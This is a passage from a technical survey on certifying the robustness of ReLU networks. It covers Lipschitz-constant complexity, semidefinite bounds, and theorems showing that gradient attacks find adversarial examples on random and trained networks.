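For the triangle network, the ℓ1 method gives L = 2 and a robust radius of 3/4. Froese and colleagues extended both methods to convex networks with any number of layers, using 2d linear programs for the ℓ1 constant and 2ᵈ for the ℓ∞ constant.

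Three groups settled the remaining case in August 2026. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) proved W[1]-hardness for the Euclidean norm in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*. Cao and colleagues, and independently Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) in *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, proved it for every rational p between 1 and ∞. An AI pipeline also found a proof for the Euclidean norm. All four proofs place points on or near a circle in the plane and use the zonotope defined by those points to encode a choice, such as which vertex of a given colour belongs to the clique. Das and colleagues' construction needs only two dimensions per colour in the Euclidean case.

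Approximation is easier when d is small. The algorithm of Cao and colleagues finds a sum within a factor 1 − ε of the longest, in time that grows as ε^(−(d−1)/2) when ε shrinks. An earlier randomized algorithm by Shenmaier takes on the order of (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ steps. For ten inputs and an error of 1 percent, these expressions are about 10⁹ and 10²³, though the first omits a factor that depends on d. Froese and colleagues compress the list of vectors and then enumerate corners, which has a worse guarantee but may be faster in practice. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that, unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable, no algorithm runs in time g(d) times a polynomial in the network's size and 1/ε, for any function g.

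In high dimension, the achievable approximation factor again depends on the norm. For p ≥ 2, efficient algorithms achieve a constant factor. For 1 < p < 2, no efficient algorithm does under standard assumptions, but *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that achieves a factor of order √(d/log d) for any norm. The algorithm draws random directions, shortens the vectors that line up too strongly with them, and records points of the zonotope along the way. For any fixed direction, the probability that some recorded point reaches far enough is not too small. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to know the best direction and can simply repeat the draws and keep the longest vector it finds.

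### Semidefinite bounds

For networks with both positive and negative output weights aᵢ, most methods bound a larger number than the Lipschitz constant L. This number is the largest norm of Σaᵢwᵢ over all sets of units, including sets that no input activates. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) call it the formal Lipschitz constant in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*.

For networks with one hidden layer, Wang and colleagues prove that an SDP approximates the formal constant within a factor of 1.783 for the ℓ∞ norm, by Grothendieck's inequality, and within √(π/2), about 1.25, for the Euclidean norm. They also show that the ℓ∞ program has the same value as the input-independent SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues, which had no approximation guarantee. The Euclidean factor is the best possible, because Briët, Regev and Saket proved in 2017 that approximating the underlying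 matrix norm within a smaller factor is NP-hard. For Euclidean attacks on networks at threshold with only helping units, this hardness result covers every radius factor γ below 1.25, not just γ = 1.

For convex networks the formal constant equals L, so the guarantee applies to L itself. With units of both signs, the formal constant can be much larger than L. An example is a network with one input and m separate spikes, each with output slopes 8, −16 and 8 as in the clique network. The function's slope is always 8, 0 or −8, so L = 8. But the formal constant allows all the positive units to be active without any of the negative ones, which gives 16m, so a bound within a factor of 1.783 of it is of little use for estimating L when m is large.

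Fazlyab and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, reached the Euclidean bound by a different route, called LipSDP. Compare two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δtᵢ be the change in what unit i compares with zero, and Δsᵢ the change in its output. The slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so Δsᵢ lies between 0 and Δtᵢ, which means

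Δsᵢ(Δtᵢ − Δsᵢ) ≥ 0.

Now suppose that for some numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 and ζ,

ζ‖Δx‖₂² − (Σaᵢ·Δsᵢ)² ≥ 2Σλᵢ·Δsᵢ(Δtᵢ − Δsᵢ)

for all Δx and Δs. The right side is never negative for changes that can actually occur, so the score changes by at most √ζ·‖Δx‖₂. The condition says that a quadratic form is never negative, and finding the smallest such ζ is an SDP. Wang and colleagues show that it is the dual of their own Euclidean program, so with one hidden layer it has the same value and the same factor of 1.25. For the triangle network this value is 3, while the true Euclidean constant is 2√2, about 2.83.

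This equivalence applies to the version of LipSDP with one multiplier per unit. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a tighter version, LipSDP-Network. Pauli and colleagues showed in 2022 that its result can fall below the true constant, so a certificate based on it may be wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested their bounds on networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST. The table shows the ℓ∞ constant for the output that scores the digit 8. The second column gives a lower bound on L, computed from gradients at 200,000 sampled inputs, and the last three columns give upper bounds.

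| Hidden units | Largest sampled gradient | Formal constant | SDP | LiPopt (linear programs) | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 175.2 | 175.2 | 185.2 | 259.4 | 578.5 |
| 256 | 307.0 | too slow to compute | 425.0 | 1,011.7 | 2,697.4 |

On the small network, the sampled gradient equals the formal constant, so both equal L, and the SDP bound is only 6 percent too high. On the larger network, the SDP bound is at most 38 percent too high. These trained networks evidently do not resemble the row of spikes. The SDP took 71 seconds on the larger network, compared with about 45 minutes for LiPopt.

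A certificate at x* needs only the network's slopes near x*. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) compute an SDP bound on the Lipschitz constant around a given input and use the dual program to test whether the bound is exact. For networks with hundreds of units these SDPs are too large, so they first replace the network with a smaller one that has the same outputs near that input.

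### Why a good constant can give a poor radius

For a network with only helping units, all at their thresholds at x*, the attacker's largest gain within δ is exactly δL. The robust radius is then |f(x*)|/L, and approximating one is the same as approximating the other. In general, even the exact constant may say little about the radius. Consider a network with one input and one hidden unit,

f(x) = 1 − 100·max(0, x − 10),

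attacked at x* = 0. The score reaches zero at x = 10.01, so the robust radius is 10.01. But L = 100, and the certificate covers only 0.01. The steep part of the function is simply far away. A local constant solves this problem, since the slope is 0 everywhere within 10 of x*.

For the function 1 + 100·max(0, x) at x* = 0, the certificate is only 0.01 even if the Lipschitz constant is computed just near x*, because the slope immediately to the right of x* is 100. The true robust radius is infinite, since the score never falls below 1. The certificate is loose because the Lipschitz constant ignores direction, so a slope that raises the score of the correct class counts as much as one that lowers it.

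Better algorithms for computing L cannot close this gap. An efficient algorithm already approximates L within a factor of 2k + 1 for every network with one hidden layer, but no efficient algorithm approximates the robust radius of these networks within any factor unless P = NP.

Whoever trains the network can choose among many functions that give the same classes. The first example classifies every input exactly as 10.01 − x does, and 10.01 − x has L = 1 and an exact certificate at every point. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) proves that such a function exists for every decision boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce. One such function is the distance to the boundary, with a minus sign in class −1. A ReLU network cannot always represent it, because the points at a given Euclidean distance from the boundary form an arc around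 a corner, and a piecewise linear function has no curved level sets.

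## Random and trained networks: when a gradient step provably succeeds

A gradient attack such as projected gradient descent that starts at the center of the triangle network, z = 0, does not move from it, although an adversarial example exists within a budget of 0.4. All six hidden units are at their thresholds there, and their weight vectors come in opposite pairs, so the computed gradient is zero whichever value the software uses for the slope of a ReLU at 0.

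Starting at a random point of the cube solves this problem, because small steps then complete an attack by pushing the largest coordinate up to 0.4 and the smallest down to −0.4.

Random starts do not always help, though. Replace the triangle with a square:

f(z) = 3 − (|z₁ − z₂| + |z₂ − z₃| + |z₃ − z₄| + |z₄ − z₁|).

The bracket reaches 8r at (r, −r, r, −r), so the robust radius is again 3/8. A gradient attack raises a coordinate that is above both its neighbours, lowers one that is below both, and leaves one that is between its neighbours unchanged. It finds the maximum only if two opposite corners of the square both start above the other two, which has probability 1/3. Otherwise it stops with a bracket of 4r, and at a budget of 0.4 the score is still 1.4. With ten separate squares and a constant of 31, an attack with the same budget must reach the maximum in all ten squares, so only one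 random start in 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) succeeds.

Gradient attacks run in polynomial time, so unless P = NP they fail on some depth-2 networks at every radius factor, even with better step sizes or restarts. But those networks have to be specially designed. Since 2020, a series of theorems has shown that gradient attacks succeed on most networks with random weights, and some of the results extend to trained networks.

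### The linear case

In these theorems, the size of a perturbation is its Euclidean length. Here d is the number of inputs, k is the number of hidden units, and the input x has length √d, so its coordinates are of size about 1.

Suppose a linear score f(x) = w·x has independent Gaussian weights with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and the input x has length √d. Then f(x) is a standard Gaussian, while the gradient w has length about 1. The distance from x to the other class is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, which is below 2 for about 95 percent of draws of w. With 784 inputs, x has length 28. In those cases, moving every coordinate up or down by 0.09 is also enough to reach the other class.

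Daniely and Mehalel (2026) point out in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a perturbation much smaller than ‖x‖/√d usually cannot flip the sign of a random linear function. Therefore, no theorem about random networks in general can guarantee much smaller adversarial perturbations.

### Why one step is enough

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that a wide random network behaves almost like this linear function near x. Their network has no biases:

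f(x) = (1/√k)·Σᵢ aᵢ·max(0, wᵢ·x).

The vectors wᵢ are Gaussian with variance 1/d per coordinate, and each aᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. About half the units help the attack and half hinder it.

**The output is small.** Each wᵢ·x is a standard Gaussian, and the square of max(0, wᵢ·x) averages 1/2. The random signs aᵢ make the products of different units in f(x)² cancel on average. So f(x)² averages 1/2, and the output typically has size around 0.7, however many units there are.

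**The gradient is large.** It is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the active units, divided by √k. Whether unit i is active depends only on the part of wᵢ parallel to x, so the perpendicular part is still a Gaussian vector of length about 1, independent of which units are active. Adding about k/2 such vectors and dividing by √k gives a length of about 0.7.

**The gradient changes little over the step.** A perturbation z can switch unit i only if |wᵢ·z| is at least |wᵢ·x|. For a perturbation of length R, |wᵢ·z| is typically around R/√d and |wᵢ·x| around 1. With R = 2 and d = 784, a perturbation perpendicular to x switches about 2.3 percent of the units. This changes the gradient by a vector of length √0.023 ≈ 0.15, about a fifth of the gradient's length.

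The last estimate holds for a perturbation chosen independently of the weights, but a gradient step depends on them. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the change for all perturbations of length up to R at once. They first bound it on a fine grid of perturbations, then extend the bound to the points in between. A ReLU network's gradient can jump between grid points, but they show that at most 4d units might switch there. Together, these units contribute on the order of √(d/k) to the gradient, up to logarithmic factors. This contribution is small only if k is much larger than d, which is why the theorem has a lower limit on the width.

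Now choose the length of the step so that the linear approximation predicts a new score of −f(x). If the gradient changes by less than a fraction ε of its length along the way, the true new score differs from the prediction by at most 2ε|f(x)|. The sign therefore flips whenever ε is below 1/2. The step has length 2|f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂, which stays bounded as d grows, while x has length √d. ∎

Opposing units do not prevent the gradient step from succeeding here because so few units switch on or off. The units that stay active enter the gradient with the correct sign, and the linear approximation already accounts for them. Bubeck and colleagues add that a step along Σ aᵢwᵢ, summed over all units, would also work. This direction does not depend on x, so the same perturbation, up to sign and size, works on most inputs.

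The theorem holds for sufficiently large d, but in experiments the gradient step also worked on networks of modest size. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and units, it flipped the class in all 10,000 trials.

### Which widths the theorems cover

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. With far fewer units than inputs, the weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the terms aᵢwᵢ cannot cancel, whichever units are active. The gradient can change direction near x, but its length stays above a constant. Following it continuously (gradient flow) therefore lowers the score at a steady rate until the class changes.

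Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers and closed the gap at widths close to d. They also showed that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random network whose depth grows polynomially with d can be almost constant. Such a network puts every input in the same class, so it has no adversarial examples.

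Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on the width. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in a whole ball, and they work out the joint distribution of the scores before and after the step.

For networks with one hidden layer, the conditions are as follows. "About" hides constants.

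| Theorem | Random weights | Hidden units k | Perturbation divided by ‖x‖ | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Gaussian | growing, but k/d tends to 0 | 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors | gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Gaussian, output weights ±1 | from about d·(log d)² to about exp(d^0.24) | about 1/√d | one step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Gaussian | the smaller of k and d exceeds a power of the logarithm of the larger | about 1/√d | one step |
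| Montanari and Wu | Gaussian | any number that grows with d | 1/√d times a factor that may grow arbitrarily slowly | one step |

Results for fully connected networks have changed little since 2022. Newer work studies convolutional networks, the usual type for images. Daniely and Mehalel prove that one gradient step of bounded length finds an adversarial example for these networks with probability at least 0.95. Their proof covers smooth versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself, though they expect the result to hold for it too.

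An older explanation of adversarial examples applies to any classifier. If inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and each class takes up a fixed share of it, then most inputs are close to the boundary between classes. Montanari and Wu observe that this explains why adversarial examples are common but not why a single gradient step finds them.

### Training that barely moves the weights

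In very wide networks, training can fit the data while moving each weight vector only slightly from its random initial value. Researchers call this lazy training. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) showed that such networks stay easy to attack.

The inputs have length 1, and the coordinates of each wᵢ are drawn with variance 1. The score is the signed sum of the hidden outputs divided by √k, and its gradient has length about √(d/2) before training. Suppose training moves each wᵢ by at most C/√k for some constant C and leaves the output weights unchanged. Each hidden output then changes by at most C/√k, so the score changes by at most C. The gradient remains of order √d. One gradient step of length about 1/√d therefore still flips the class.

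The theorem covers all weights in this range at once, however they were found. Even adversarial training, which trains on attacked inputs, therefore cannot produce a robust network without moving the weights outside this range. For any distribution over inputs of length 1, at least 90 percent of inputs have an adversarial example within distance 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

The width must lie between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24). If the constants in these limits were 1, no width would satisfy both until d reached about three million. The experiments are more informative about ordinary sizes. In them, accuracy under attack dropped sharply at perturbations of about 1/√d and improved when the weights could move further from their starting values.

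### Training towards a large margin

If training continues for long enough, the weights do move far. For depth-2 ReLU networks, there is a description of where they end up. Consider gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the logistic or exponential loss, and suppose that at some point the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved that the weights then converge, up to scaling, to a stationary point of the problem

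minimize the sum of squares of all weights and biases, subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Small weights sound like a recipe for robustness, but they can have the opposite effect. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example with d training inputs, where xᵢ has √d in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere. Half of them have class +1 and half −1. Two networks with one unit per example both give every example a score of exactly yᵢ:

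- Network A has hidden weights wᵢ = 2xᵢ/d, biases −1 and output weights yᵢ.
- Network B has hidden weights wᵢ = xᵢ/d, biases 0 and output weights yᵢ.

For d = 784, the squared parameters add up to 1,572 in network A and 785 in network B, so B does better on the minimization problem. In A, the biases keep every unit off except the example's own, and no perturbation shorter than √d/2 = 14 changes the class. In B, all the other units are exactly at their thresholds, so a perturbation of length 2.83 is enough to change the class of a positive example. It adds 4/√d to each of the 392 coordinates that correspond to negative examples. Each of their units then outputs 4/d, which together subtracts 2 from the score and lowers it from 1 to −1.

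A gradient attack on B may miss the adversarial perturbation. If the software treats the slope of a ReLU at 0 as 0, the gradient at xᵢ involves only that example's own unit. Following this gradient lowers the score only to 0, which still counts as class +1. Adding a tiny random displacement before the first step activates about half of the negative units, so the gradient then includes them.

The two networks only illustrate the effect. The theorem itself applies to every stationary point, with any number of hidden units, if the training data meet these conditions:

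- there are m inputs, all of length √d
- each class contains at least a fixed fraction c of them
- m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest |xᵢ·xⱼ| for two different inputs.

Then there is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, of length at most a constant times √(d/m)/c, that changes the class of every training example when subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones. Yet with m or more hidden units, there is always a network that resists perturbations of order √d on the same data.

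This is because at a stationary point each hidden weight vector is a combination of the training inputs. A unit with a positive output weight has non-negative coefficients on positive examples and non-positive ones on negative examples, and these signs are reversed for a unit with a negative output weight. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, subtracting a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ from a positive example lowers tⱼ for every opposing unit and raises it for every helping unit, or leaves it unchanged. Moving in this single direction therefore suppresses all the opposing units, which are what make the problem intractable in the worst case.

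The condition on m limits the result to small training sets. With 784 inputs, it allows 261 training examples if they are exactly perpendicular, but only about five if they are random points on the sphere. In experiments, the effect also appeared with much larger training sets. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the class of every point whose margin was within 10 percent of the smallest. In the larger training sets, at least 92 percent of the points were in this group. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

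### From training points to new inputs

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a version for inputs the network has not seen, with training sets that can be larger than d. The inputs come from K equally likely clusters, each with a single class. Cluster j is a Gaussian with mean μⱼ of length √d and standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every direction. If p is the largest |μᵢ·μⱼ| for two different clusters and q = 4σ√d·ln d, the theorem requires

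K(p + q + 1) ≤ (d − q + 1)/10.

It also needs each class to contain a fraction c of the clusters, and the number of training examples to be at least K(ln d)² and at most a bound that grows faster than any power of d.

Every stationary point then classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but adding or subtracting a single vector of length about √(d/K)/c changes the class it assigns to almost all of them. For the same data, there is a network that withstands perturbations of length √d/8. When the clusters are tight, a simpler classifier that gives each input the class of its nearest training example is just as accurate, and changing its output takes a perturbation of length of order √d.

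A linear classifier with weights Σ yⱼμⱼ/d explains the factor √K. Its score is of order 1 in every cluster, but its gradient has a component for each of the K means, so the gradient's length is about √(K/d). The trained ReLU network is not linear, but it is also sensitive in all K directions, whereas a robust network would be sensitive only in the direction of the input's own cluster.

This theorem also applies only in very high dimensions. Even with perpendicular means, ten clusters with σ = 1 satisfy its condition only when d exceeds about 50 million.

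Both margin theorems describe the limit of infinitely long training. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies how fast gradient descent converges, from the perspective of adversarial robustness.

### Directions the data never use

Some trained networks can also be proved non-robust without any assumption about how long training lasts. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) assume that all inputs lie in a linear subspace, with ℓ dimensions perpendicular to it. The network has no biases, and training changes only the hidden weights. Each gradient update adds multiples of training inputs to the weight vectors, so their components perpendicular to the subspace keep their random initial values, which an attacker can exploit.

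With k hidden units and standard initial weights, the theorem requires

ℓ ≥ 32(k − 1)·log(k²d).

With high probability, an input x in the subspace then has an adversarial example at a distance of at most

8√2·|f(x)|·(k/k′)·√(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of helping units that are active at x. The perturbation is perpendicular to all the data, so it does not make the input look any more like the other class. Its direction is the same for every input, up to sign.

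The perturbation uses the leftover components of all the units, so it lowers tᵢ for every opposing unit and raises it for every helping one. The gradient contains only active units, and a step along it might switch on opposing units that were inactive. The proof requires the leftover components to be almost perpendicular to each other, which is why ℓ must be large. With 784 inputs, the condition allows at most three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their proof.

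The same analysis suggests two remedies. Smaller initial weights reduce the weight component that remains in the unused directions, and a penalty on the squared weights shrinks that component at every step. In experiments, smaller initial first-layer weights moved the class boundary further away in the unused directions but had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace.

### Certifying typical networks

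These theorems do not imply that a network is robust when the attack fails. They show that the attack succeeds with high probability over random weights, or guarantee its success for particular training data, and a network on which it fails may not meet those assumptions. Networks trained against gradient attacks are an obvious example. One is the digit network on which the semidefinite attack often succeeded where projected gradient descent had failed.

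For the random networks of Bubeck and colleagues, however, a reasonable certificate is easy to get. Let W be the matrix with rows wᵢ. Every gradient of f is Wᵀs/√k for some vector s with entries 0, 1 or −1, so its length is at most the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. This factor is quick to compute, and for a large Gaussian matrix it is about 1 + √(k/d). With 1,024 units and 784 inputs it is 2.14, which certifies a radius of 0.47·|f(x)|. The linear approximation puts the nearest adversarial example at about 1.41·|f(x)|. Together, an attack and a certificate achieve a radius factor of about 3 on most of these networks, while no factor is possible in the worst case.

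The certificate gets worse as the network gets wider, because the stretching factor grows like √(k/d). A semidefinite bound would not prevent this, because it allows any set of units to be active, and the units whose vectors aᵢwᵢ point towards one side already give about 0.4·√(k/d). A tighter certificate would have to use the fact that no input activates such a set. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) studies how large the true constants are, not how fast an algorithm can certify them for a given network.

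There seems to be little work on whether certification is hard on average. Soltanalian's theorem comes closest, but it applies to a network that an adversary has chosen, with small noise added. Feige's 2002 hypothesis gives a more direct argument. In almost all random 3SAT formulas with a large enough constant number of clauses per variable, every assignment violates more than a tenth of the clauses, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Feige's hypothesis is that no efficient algorithm can identify most of these formulas as unsatisfiable without also misidentifying some satisfiable formula.

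When a random formula is encoded in Soltanalian's 3SAT network, without noise and with the same threshold as before, the network is robust within the cube for almost every formula, but not for a satisfiable one. A sound verifier that certified most of these networks would therefore refute most random formulas, which no efficient algorithm can do if Feige's hypothesis holds. Gradient attacks would fail on almost all of these networks because the cube contains no adversarial examples. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for networks with Gaussian weights or for trained networks.
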